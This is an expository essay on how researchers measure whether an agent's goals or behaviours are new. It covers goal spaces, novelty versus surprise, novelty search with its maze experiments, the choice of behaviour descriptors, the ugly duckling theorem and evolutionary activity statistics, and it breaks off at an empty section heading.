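# Measuring whether a goal is new: open-endedness and the role of the observer

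## Goals, novelty and observers: the basic ideas

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the standard example. In artificial intelligence, researchers look for the same property in agents that set their own goals, meaning programs or robots that choose what to attempt without being given a task by a user. When such an agent produces a goal that nobody gave it, researchers need a way to tell whether the goal is new or the agent has only recombined what its designer supplied.

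This question already arises with real systems. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant each a body on a simulated island, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring to handle. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but named no task, and each copy ran for thirty hours with a set of text files as its memory. One copy spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Later it wrote "I want to try something I've never done: basketball", laid the ring flat on a ledge as a hoop and threw cubes at it from below. The agent's notes supported its claim that it had never done this, which counts in favour of calling the goal new. But basketball is an old game, and the training text of the underlying language model must have described it many times, which counts against calling the goal new.

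A robot arm at a table of coloured blocks might set itself one goal after another: "stack three", then "stack four", then "line them up by colour", then "balance one on its edge". Most people would feel that the last goal is a bigger departure than "stack four", but explaining why requires some vocabulary.

### Goals and goal spaces

In this field, a goal is a pair g = (z, R), as defined in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020). The term z is a compact representation of the outcome, such as a sentence or a list of target positions, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For "stack four", R might return 1 when four blocks are stacked in a single tower and 0 otherwise. Two robots that both print "stack four" have different goals if one counts a tower that stands for an instant as success and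 the other requires it to stand for a full minute.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals. Even an agent that only selects among goals an engineer has defined qualifies. More advanced agents also learn how to represent goals and how to test whether they have been achieved. So knowing that an agent is autotelic isn't enough to conclude that it ever comes up with anything new.

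An agent can only choose goals that its representation can express. The set of all such goals is the goal space, and it can be tiny. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models in an alchemy game where the player decides, trial by trial, which of six potions to try to brew. The people explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed poorly. People and models chose goals differently, but both were limited to the same six potions.

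Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built a simulated arm with three blocks, very close to the robot in the example. Their system describes the table with nine yes-or-no facts. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six record, for each ordered pair, whether one block is above the other. Of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations, 35 are physically possible. Each of the 35 is a possible goal, and the agent rewards itself when the table matches the one it has picked. It can aim only at arrangements it has already come across, so its list of goals grows as it plays, and it favours goals where its success rate is low and changing.

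The agent chooses which goals to practise and when, but its designers fixed the set of possible goals. "Stack three blocks" is one of the 35 goals, but "balance a block on its edge" cannot be, because none of the nine facts the system records describes a block's tilt. If the arm happened to balance a block that way, the system would record only which blocks were near or above which others, so the agent could not later set that feat as a goal.

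A designer can enlarge the space. *Help Me Explore* (2022) used the same scheme with five blocks, which gives ten pairs and 30 facts. Those facts have more than a billion combinations, of which the arm can physically reach about 70,000. The space is now two thousand times larger and includes "stack four", but it still doesn't include tilt.

Drawing a goal from a space is thus different from extending the space, which for this robot would mean adding a fact about tilt and a way to test it. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a problem first-order when all the goals come from one space, and second-order when one process keeps generating goal spaces while another generates goals inside them. They also point out that an agent can keep drawing new goals from one space forever. If the goal is to count to N, there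 is always a larger N, and the same is true of "stack N" if the supply of blocks is unlimited. An endless supply of distinct goals is therefore not evidence that the agent has extended the space.

Language makes it harder to tell whether a goal is new. Most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey can sample goals only from the range of what they have already encountered. The IMAGINE algorithm is an exception, because it recombines the sentences for goals it has met into sentences for goals it has not. Such a goal is outside the agent's experience, but the rule for recombining sentences already made it possible. If an agent states its goals in ordinary English, as on the island, the space of possible goals contains practically anything a person could describe, including "balance one on its edge", so we learn very little about whether a goal is new from knowing that it lies in that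 space.

### Three blanks in the word "new"

"New", like "taller", is incomplete without a comparison. To judge whether an item is new, we need a reference set of earlier or known items and a rule for deciding when two items count as the same. An item x is new, relative to a reference set H and a rule, if nothing in H counts as the same as x under that rule.

Suppose the robot has so far stacked nothing higher than three and now announces "stack four". The answer varies with the reference set and the rule:

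| Reference set | Two goals are the same if they have | Is "stack four" new? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own log | the same height of tower | Yes |
| The robot's own log | the same kind of activity | No |
| Every goal the five-block system can express | the same arrangement of blocks | No |
| Everything children have built with blocks | the same height of tower | No |

Measuring whether a goal is new also requires distinguishing the goal from the sentence that describes it. If a robot prints "stack four" one day and "make a tower of four" the next, it has only reworded the same goal.

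One of the island agents filled in all three places for itself. It drew a figure on the ground in twenty-five consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it went through a list of what it had already built and picked a shape that was missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Whether the agent had many new goals or repeated one depends on whether goals are compared by shape or by kind of activity. Cloos and colleagues faced the same choice when they counted activities across runs. They had a language model label each stretch of behaviour from a fixed list, and they acknowledge that the list limits how much diversity they can detect.

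A rule that counts a goal as new if it differs in any way from earlier goals is useless because every goal would pass, since no two towers stand on exactly the same spot. It is equally useless to treat goals as the same whenever they share any feature, because then no goal would be new. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne thought that every stimulus an adult human or animal meets resembles something familiar, because even a bizarre nonsense figure consists of lines and curves seen many times before. Similarly, the goal "balance one on its edge" still involves a block and a table. A workable rule has to fall between these extremes, and someone has to decide where.

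### New to one mind and new in history

The best-known distinction between reference sets comes from Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. The idea is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, as far as anyone knows. Every H-creative idea is therefore P-creative, but not every P-creative idea is H-creative. For example, children regularly have P-creative ideas that have been in textbooks for years.

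Value and surprise are separate requirements for creativity. For goals, the important distinction is between personal novelty, judged against one person's past, and historical novelty, judged against all of human history. Balancing a block on its edge can be a new goal for the blocks robot, but it is certainly old in human history. Personal novelty seems right for asking whether a learner is still growing, and historical novelty for asking whether a machine has invented something.

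Some cases fall in between. Six of the island agents found that a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the jump's velocity and flies far higher than one thrown from the ground. Cloos and colleagues, who wrote the simulator, had not known that it allowed this. The trick was new to each of those agents and to the designers, though it would not surprise a physicist. Language models also make it harder to say what "one mind" covers. Basketball was new to the agent if its past consists only of its memory files, but not if its past also includes the model's training text.

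Boden also sorted creative processes by how they work, and her categories fit the earlier point about goal spaces. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes combinational creativity as joining features of existing ideas, exploratory creativity as moving through a space of possible ideas, and transformational creativity as changing the rules that define the space. Boden meant these categories to describe processes, since different processes can lead to the same product. So to tell whether the robot extended its goal space, we need to know how the goal "balance one on its edge" came about, not just how it is worded.

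### Novelty and surprise

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) argues that it is a mistake to use "novel" and "surprising" interchangeably, as people often do. Something is novel to an observer when the observer's memory contains nothing close enough to it, so detecting novelty requires a record of the past. Detecting surprise requires a prediction, because something is surprising when it conflicts with what the observer expected.

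A locked car door is a simple example of surprise without novelty. A driver who presses the unlock button, pulls the handle and finds the door locked is surprised, even though locked doors are familiar. A more elaborate example comes from the composer Peter Schickele, who wrote comic pieces under the name P.D.Q. Bach. In one of them, he quotes a famous Beethoven theme but replaces Beethoven's continuation with a banal one. Beethoven's version is very rare in Western music generally (its probability is below 0.007) and the banal one is common, yet listeners laugh at the common one because they know how the piece should go. Rarity is also different from novelty. An event that happened once, long ago, has a low estimated probability of happening again, but it would not be novel to someone who remembers it vividly.

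It is less clear whether novelty can occur without surprise. Barto and colleagues suggest that surprise may always accompany novelty, at least for an observer who is always making predictions, because that observer could not have predicted an item absent from memory. The block-stacking robot seems to be a counterexample. Someone who has watched it stack two blocks and then three will expect "stack four", although the record contains no tower of four. Barto and colleagues themselves accept that expectations can come from inference as well as repetition, and an observer can infer things that are not in the record. Surprise can also occur without novelty, as when the robot returns to "stack two" after a month of building ever taller towers.

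Experiments with people support distinguishing novelty from surprise. *Novelty is not surprise* fits a learning model to people's choices in a multi-step task. It defines surprise as how unexpected the next state is, given the current state and the action just taken, and novelty as how rarely that state has occurred, regardless of what the person expected. Novelty drove people to explore, while surprise changed how fast they revised what they had learned.

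### Where the term comes from, and what an observer adds

Sigaud and colleagues found an early use of "open-ended" in work on intelligent machines in a 1969 article by A. V. Reader, who argued that the human intellect can master an unlimited range of tasks, so a machine could keep imitating it only by being open-ended too. The term's better-known history is in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. According to Soros and colleagues, the phrase "open-ended evolution" appears there in papers by Lindgren in 1991 and Ray in 1996. Researchers wanted to know why evolution in nature keeps producing new forms while evolution in a computer soon stalls. They later extended the idea beyond evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, argued that life on Earth is one instance of a wider class of processes, and that a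 brain or an artificial neural network might be another. By 2022 more than 200 machine learning papers a year were using the term "open-ended learning". Researchers still disagree on the definition. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, after any given moment, it will eventually produce something new to that observer, while a 2024 definition also requires that the observer can learn from the process's past.

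Both definitions mention an observer, which raises the question of whether applying them is a matter of opinion. Stanley and colleagues observe that gears on a bicycle look like an innovation only if the world has hills and somebody cares about climbing them. They conclude that judgements of open-endedness may be partly subjective, but add that the field can still be rigorous. This is possible because "subjective" can mean two different things. A claim is observer-relative if it is definitely true or false once someone names the observer. For example, "the church is on the left" is true for a person walking north and false for a person walking south, and neither of them is expressing a preference. A claim is a matter of taste if, even after someone names the observer, there is nothing for that observer to be wrong about.

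Novelty can depend on the observer and still be checkable. If an observer keeps the robot's log and compares towers by height, anyone with the log can check whether "stack four" is new to that observer. Sigaud and colleagues allow the observer to be either a person whose judgement nobody can inspect or an algorithm with an explicit rule. Two laboratories that apply the same algorithm to the same log will reach the same answer.

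Someone still has to choose the observer. That choice could bring taste back into the measurement, but it can also be made for good reasons. These reasons will not always single out one observer, but sometimes they do. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot will soon run out of goals has good reason to use the robot's own log, and a patent examiner has good reason to use everything on record.

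Whether a new goal is worth having depends more on taste than whether it is new. Colas and colleagues hold that people want open-ended agents to produce behaviour that people find interesting, and so must judge these agents subjectively, though they also want more objective proxies for comparing methods. A goal can easily be new without being interesting. The observer with the log would count both "stack nineteen" and "balance one on its edge" as new, even if few people found the first interesting.

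## Novelty as distance from past behaviour

A yes-or-no rule treats "stack nineteen" and "balance one on its edge" alike, because both are new. To say which is further from past behaviour, we need a measure of distance. Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed one in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, as part of an algorithm called novelty search.

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the objective and favours candidates that behave unlike earlier ones. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. "Better" usually means closer to some objective. This can backfire, because the route to an objective sometimes leads away from it at first. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where you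 free your fingers by first pushing them together. The paper calls a problem deceptive if following the objective leads the search into dead ends.

### How the algorithm scores novelty

The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run a candidate and record its behaviour descriptor, the list of features used to compare behaviours. For a robot in a maze, this could be the two coordinates of the spot where it stops.
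2. Find the k recorded behaviours nearest to it, looking both in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours that were novel when they appeared.
3. Average the distances to those k neighbours. The average is the candidate's novelty.
4. Let the candidates with the highest novelty reproduce.
5. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

As a formula, the novelty of x is

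ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest recorded behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on.

Suppose k = 2 and three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). A new robot stops at (3, 4). Its distances to the three are 5, 4 and 3, so its novelty is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Another robot stops at (0, 1), where the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 3, and scores 2. If the threshold is 3, only the robot at (3, 4) enters the archive. Now suppose one more robot stops at (3, 4). Its nearest neighbours are at distances 0 and 3, so it scores 1.5, less than half what the first robot scored there. An exact repeat still scores above zero because the formula averages over two neighbours.

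In the 2008 experiments, k was 15 and the threshold started at 3.0. The threshold fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new archive entry, and rose by 20% whenever more than four entries arrived in that time. This keeps the archive growing at a manageable rate, but because the threshold drops when the search slows down, we can't use the archive's growth to measure the rate of innovation.

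### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two simulated mazes, where a robot had 400 time steps to reach the exit. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall, and four indicated the direction of the exit. A small, evolved neural network steered the robot. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit. In the hard maze, a successful search had to pass through behaviours that ended much further from the exit than the dead ends.

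They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three kinds of selection. One favoured robots that finished near the exit, one favoured robots whose stopping point was novel, and one picked parents at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection favours | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stopping points | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
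| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search also needed only about a third as many evaluations as the objective-driven search, averaging 18,274 against 56,334. The random runs rule out the explanation that novelty search does well merely by trying many things.

These results are good evidence that rewarding distance from past behaviour can solve a deceptive problem. They are much weaker evidence that this distance measures novelty well, because success meant reaching the exit, and nobody checked whether the high-scoring behaviours were new in any other sense.

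A further experiment suggests that novelty search depends on the maze being enclosed. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that the robot could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for objective-driven search. Outside the walls, a robot can earn a high novelty score just by stopping somewhere new, without learning anything about mazes.

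Lehman and Stanley suggested in 2008 that open-endedness could mean the continual production of novelty. Without the 400-step limit, a robot that drove a little further each time into the empty space outside an open maze would meet that definition. In the enclosed maze, however, floor area is limited, so stopping points eventually crowd together and every novelty score shrinks, however inventive the routes become.

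### Choosing what to record

If the descriptor contains only a robot's stopping point, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as identical. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged this in both papers, writing that the measure "must be fitted to the domain". When goals are ranked by novelty, the choice of descriptor can reverse the order.

Suppose the blocks robot has a red, a green, a blue and a yellow block, each in its own groove and each starting at 0 cm. So far it has achieved one goal, which was to slide the red block to 10 cm. It now proposes two more:

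- Goal A: slide red to 30 cm, touching nothing else.
- Goal B: tap green, blue and yellow without moving them, then slide red to 12 cm.

We can describe each goal by the final positions of the blocks or by the set of colours the arm touches. For colours, the distance between two goals is the number of colours touched in one but not the other.

| Descriptor | Distance of A from the past goal | Distance of B from the past goal | More novel |
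|---|---|---|---|
| Final positions, in cm | 20 | 2 | A |
| Colours touched | 0 | 3 | B |

If we record both, we still have to decide how many centimetres one colour is worth. If a colour is worth w centimetres, A scores 20 and B scores 2 + 3w, so B wins whenever w is more than 6. If we simply add the two distances, the winner depends on the unit we use for position. A wins by 20 to 5 in centimetres, but B wins by 3.02 to 0.2 in metres.

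Novelty search is also hard to apply to goals because it compares behaviours rather than goals. A goal such as "stack three" can be achieved in several ways, so it may have several descriptors, and a goal that the robot never achieves has none. Comparing the goals' reward functions avoids this problem but creates others.

### Experiments that varied the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor matters by trying several on the hard maze. Recording 200 positions along the route, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, did no significant harm. Dividing the maze into squares and recording only the final square also did no significant harm until the squares became very large. With a four-by-four grid, the search still worked but took about three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the search solved the maze in just 11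 of 40 runs, because a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path have the same descriptor if they are equally far from the exit.

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) studied this more precisely in an artificial task. Each candidate consisted of four points that started in one corner of a grid of about 100 by 100 cells. The task was to get point 1 to the opposite corner, and the other three points were irrelevant. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of 70 runs did not succeed within two million evaluations. Runs took an average of 63,440 evaluations when it included only point 1.

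They then made the descriptor coarser by "folding" the grid along a diagonal, treating each cell as the same as its mirror image. Folding along the line from start to goal pairs cells with equal prospects of reaching the goal, and the average number of evaluations needed fell to 27,427. Folding along the other diagonal leaves the same number of distinct behaviours but treats the starting corner as the same as the goal corner, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. Which behaviours a descriptor distinguishes therefore matters more than how many.

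It's hard to know in advance which distinctions a behaviour descriptor should make. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two descriptors in three mazes: the robot's final position alone, and eight positions along its route. Since only the final position determined success, they expected it to be close to the ideal descriptor. It did better than the eight positions in the medium maze, no differently in the hard maze and substantially worse in a star-shaped maze, a result they called puzzling. They analysed the routes and found that many robots got stuck in the star maze's narrow corridors, where very different candidates ended at nearly the same place. They suspected that this was part of the explanation. They concluded that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as solving the original problem. Although the method ignores the objective, its designer has to consider it when choosing a descriptor.

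Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, found a similar dependence in a wider family of algorithms, which look for a collection of behaviours that differ from one another and are each as good as possible of their kind. The group's larger follow-up, *Quality Diversity* (2016), compared two descriptors. One was the robot's final position, and the other was the direction it mostly faced (north, east, south or west) during each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours. In two difficult mazes, every search that used only the direction descriptor made less progress than plain objective-driven search, and every search that used final positions made more.

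Three runs on an easier maze produced all 1,024 patterns of facing directions, but many of those patterns came from robots that never left the trap around the starting point. Under the direction descriptor, there was no new behaviour left to find in those runs.

Direction would still be the better descriptor for somebody who wanted robots that drive in unusual patterns. *Quality Diversity* points out that the variety people want is often unrelated to performance, as when they want walking creatures with different numbers of legs. It recommends searching with both kinds of descriptor at once, which gave some of the best results in all three mazes.

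This choice still arises in large AI systems. Those three runs used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible descriptors into bins and keeps the best candidate in each. According to the web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta has since used MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts in its work on Llama 3, and Google has used it in AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering new mathematics.

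### Learning the descriptor from data

In the vast majority of this work, researchers pick the descriptor by hand for each task, as *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) observes. The alternative is to learn it, often with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the observation from that list. The list becomes the descriptor, so researchers don't have to specify what the numbers represent.

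Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, used this approach in Lenia, a family of simulated worlds in which smooth patterns grow and move on a grid, somewhat like microbes. An autoencoder turned each pattern into a descriptor d. The researchers then ranked patterns on three scores: how stable the pattern was over time, how far it was from the average pattern, and how empty its neighbourhood was. The last of these is a variation on the formula for ρ:

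sparsity(d) = −Σ exp(−|d − dₐ|² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over every archived descriptor dₐ. An archived pattern very close to d contributes almost −1 and a distant one almost 0, with σ setting what counts as close. A pattern far from all the archived ones therefore scores near 0, and one with many close neighbours scores well below 0.

Over 50 runs of each method, the final populations were 0.91% more varied than when selection favoured stability alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers also measured variety with the numbers the autoencoder produced, so we can infer little from the result about whether the patterns would look more varied under another descriptor.

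As Lorantos and Spector claim, their method reduces the reliance on hand-designed features, because the designer no longer has to foresee every feature that might matter. If the blocks robot learned its descriptor from photographs of the table, the descriptor could include tilt even if no engineer had thought of it.

But the designer still makes most of the choice indirectly, by deciding what the autoencoder observes, which examples it trains on, how long the list is and which reconstruction errors count most. If it observes only photographs of the final scene, it will miss the taps in goal B, because tapping a block without moving it doesn't change the photograph. A block that slides across the table changes many more pixels than one that tips onto its edge, so a network that minimises pixel errors is more likely to encode the slide. If the designer retrains the network as the record grows,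 the distances between old behaviours change too, so a goal's novelty can rise or fall after it was first measured. Using a foundation model's internal representation as the descriptor shifts the choice to the people who assembled that model's training data.

### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that a designer can't avoid the choice by recording every feature and counting them all equally. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* explains that Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

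The theorem is about predicates, which are descriptions that are true of some things and false of others. It states that any two distinguishable things have the same number of predicates in common as any other two. We can prove this by counting. Take three goals, and suppose that the robot has so far achieved only "stack three":

| Predicate | "Stack three" | "Stack four" | "Balance one on its edge" |
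|---|---|---|---|
| Uses exactly three blocks | Yes | No | No |
| Uses exactly four blocks | No | Yes | No |
| Uses exactly one block | No | No | Yes |
| Builds a tower | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses fewer than four blocks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is missing from the robot's log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses at least one block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses nine blocks | No | No | No |

These eight rows are all the possible patterns of yes and no for three goals. Any other predicate would repeat one of these patterns, so it would add nothing to a comparison of these goals. Any two goals both have a yes in exactly two rows and differ in exactly four. "Stack three" and "stack four" are both towers, but "stack three" and "balance one on its edge" both use fewer than four blocks, and the two similarities count equally.

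The same argument works for any number of things, n. Each predicate gives a yes or a no for each thing, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. Any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because once both have a yes, each of the other n − 2 things can have either answer. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true only of the first thing and 2ⁿ⁻² only of the second, so the two differ on 2ⁿ⁻¹ predicates, half of the total.

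Novelty search could not rank new goals if its descriptor listed every predicate and its distance were the number of differences. Each new goal would be at the same distance, 2ⁿ⁻¹, from every goal in the record, so every new goal would have the same ρ. ρ would then only distinguish new goals from old ones, as the yes-or-no rule does.

Blumson argues that it is hard to avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding artificial predicates and allowing only real properties, since many theories that recognise fewer properties lead to the same conclusion in another way. For example, he argues that on the philosopher David Armstrong's theory, each thing has at most one property, so any two different things resemble each other to degree zero. The predicates in the table are also fairly ordinary, including the ones that make "balance one on its edge" similar to a tower. In *Epistemological Relativity*,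 Watanabe (1986) put his theorem in the same class as Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In both cases, the result depends on which predicates we treat as basic.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to those that are more natural or important. If "builds a tower" has a weight of 5 and every other property has a weight of 1, the properties shared by "stack three" and "stack four" have a total weight of 6, while those shared by each of the other two pairs have a total of 2. "Balance one on its edge" is now the odd one out, as most people would expect. A behaviour descriptor is a cruder version of this, since it gives some weight to the features it includes and none to the rest.

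As with the choice of observer, a purpose can justify preferring some weights to others. Kistemaker and Whiteson's two ways of folding the grid make the same number of distinctions, but one makes the task easier and the other nearly ruins it. An engineer who wants to know whether the blocks robot is gaining motor skills has good reason to weight tilt heavily, while one who wants the robot to tidy a table has good reason to give more weight to final positions. In the maze, the purpose was to reach the exit. An agent that sets its own goals has no such purpose given to it, so whoever wants to know how new its goals are has to supply one.

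## Novelty as lasting change in an evolving population

Novelty search scores a behaviour as soon as it appears, so a robot that stops in an empty corner scores well even if stopping there never leads to anything. Researchers in artificial life developed a different measure, which counts an innovation only if it lasts. They track a population of evolving organisms and check which innovations are still present after some time.

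Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, wanted to distinguish evolution from other kinds of change. A turbulent fluid changes constantly without evolving, and useless DNA can accumulate in a population without affecting how its members live. Bedau and Packard argued that in evolution, new genetic material arrives and organisms keep using it.

They tried the idea on simulated bugs that searched for food. Each bug had a table of 1,024 genes, and each gene set how the bug moved when the food nearby formed a particular pattern. A counter for each gene went up by one whenever the bug used that gene. Offspring inherited the counts along with the genes, but a mutation reset that gene's count to zero. Because moving used up food, a gene that bugs kept using over many generations must on average have led them to at least as much food as its moves used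 up. Nobody had to decide whether a gene was valuable or interesting, since useless genes tended to die out with the bugs that carried them.

### How to compute the statistics

It is rarely possible to observe how often a living thing uses a gene, and impossible for a fossil. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, therefore counted existence instead of use. The researcher first chooses the components to track, such as genes, whole genotypes or biological families. Each component i has a counter aᵢ(t), which goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists and drops out of the sums if the component dies out. Four statistics follow:

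- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
- Total activity is A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), the sum of all the counters.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity is (1 / D(t)) · Σ aᵢ(t), where the sum includes only counters between a lower bound a₀ and an upper bound a₁.

The two bounds define a narrow range of counts, high enough to suggest that a component is useful but low enough that it is still fairly recent.

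Suppose component A exists throughout a five-step run, B exists only at steps 2 and 3, and C appears at step 3 and stays. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the band contain only the number 3.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter of B | – | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Counter of C | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
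| Total activity | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

A registers as new activity at step 3 and C at step 5. B dies out before its counter reaches 3, so it never registers.

A component can also last through luck. To estimate how much luck contributes, Bedau and colleagues ran a neutral shadow, a copy of the system in which chance replaces selection. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies. Components in the shadow last only by chance, so the researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real activity. If the shadow's mean activity at step 5 were 1.5, the normalised mean would be 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

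The shadow also helps to place the band. Low counts are more common in the shadow, and high counts are more common in the real run. The band surrounds the value in between at which a count is equally likely to have come from either.

### Classes of long-term dynamics

Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes, and Alastair Channon, whose system Geb appears in the table, later divided the third.

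| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with extreme mutation rates; every neutral shadow of Echo |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interactions |
| 3a: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |
| 3b: unbounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Unbounded | Geb |
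| 3c: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Unbounded | None by 2006 |

Some later papers add a class for systems that keep old components without producing new ones, so they call the unbounded classes 4a, 4b and 4c.

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters in their genomes. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the interaction rate and the resources agents need to keep running across their whole workable range, and diversity was bounded every time. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* also found bounded diversity in Ecolab, and traced it to a mutation rule that preserves the density of connections between species.

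For the fossil record, Bedau and colleagues used one data set of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity grew over the long run and new families kept appearing. Life on Earth has no neutral shadow, so the researchers assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils had adaptive value, which is an easier test than the one applied to Echo. They also warned that there are more recent fossils to study than old ones, which would make diversity seem to grow even if it had not. The contrast between Echo and the biosphere may well be real, but their curves aren't measured to the same standard.

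"Unbounded" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A statistic is unbounded if the highest value it has reached, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. A quantity that grows like √t therefore counts as bounded even though it never stops growing, because √t / t approaches zero.

### Geb and the corrected shadow

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each holding at most one agent. An agent's genome is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing a small neural network, and the network controls when the agent turns, moves, mates or kills the agent in front of it. Geb has no fitness function, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do.

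Channon gave a fuller account in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). He chose the growth rules as components because Geb's genomes keep changing in ways that have no effect. He counted only the rules that an agent used, and ignored the parts of a rule where mutations often make no difference. In a typical run of six million time steps, mean activity kept growing much faster than in the shadow and new activity stayed positive, which put Geb in class 3b.

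Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow starts out identical to the real population but drifts away from it, and after millions of steps it no longer shows what chance would do to the real organisms. Mean activity is also too easy to inflate. If a system always holds 50 components and one of them never dies, that component alone raises the mean by 1/50 in every step. The median avoids this problem, but when Channon computed it with the original shadow, it grew in both runs and he could draw no firm conclusion from the difference.

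He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps, and subtracted the shadow's activity from the real population's separately for each component. A component gains a point if it survives only in the real population and loses one if it survives only in the shadow. If it survives in both, its score doesn't change. In the earlier example, suppose A also survives in the resetting shadow for four of its five steps, but C never does. A's normalised activity is 5 − 4 = 1 and C's is 3 − 0 = 3. C now scores higher despite being younger, because A would mostly have survived by chance.

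Comparing the real population with its shadow gives a principled threshold for new activity. If a component makes no difference to survival, chance is as likely to remove it from the real population as from the shadow, so its score varies symmetrically around zero. The most negative score in a run therefore shows roughly how far chance alone can move a score in either direction. In Geb no score fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a component as new and useful when its score first reached +30.

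Geb also passed the stricter test. In the typical run, normalised median activity kept growing and new activity stayed positive. Of the twenty runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributed this to the small population of at most 400 agents.

It is much less clear what new behaviour evolved in Geb. The first successful species spins in tight circles while trying to fight and mate. "Rebels" then appear that turn to face the spinning agents and attack them. Channon could say only that later species shared features with earlier ones but were different. The statistics are good evidence that useful new rules kept appearing in Geb, though nobody could describe the new behaviour those rules produced.

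The corrected procedure is strict. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied it to 20 runs of ToLSim, a simulated world of predators and prey, with two million steps per run. Before they subtracted a shadow, total activity looked unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After they subtracted it, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero.

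### Measuring the hallmarks separately

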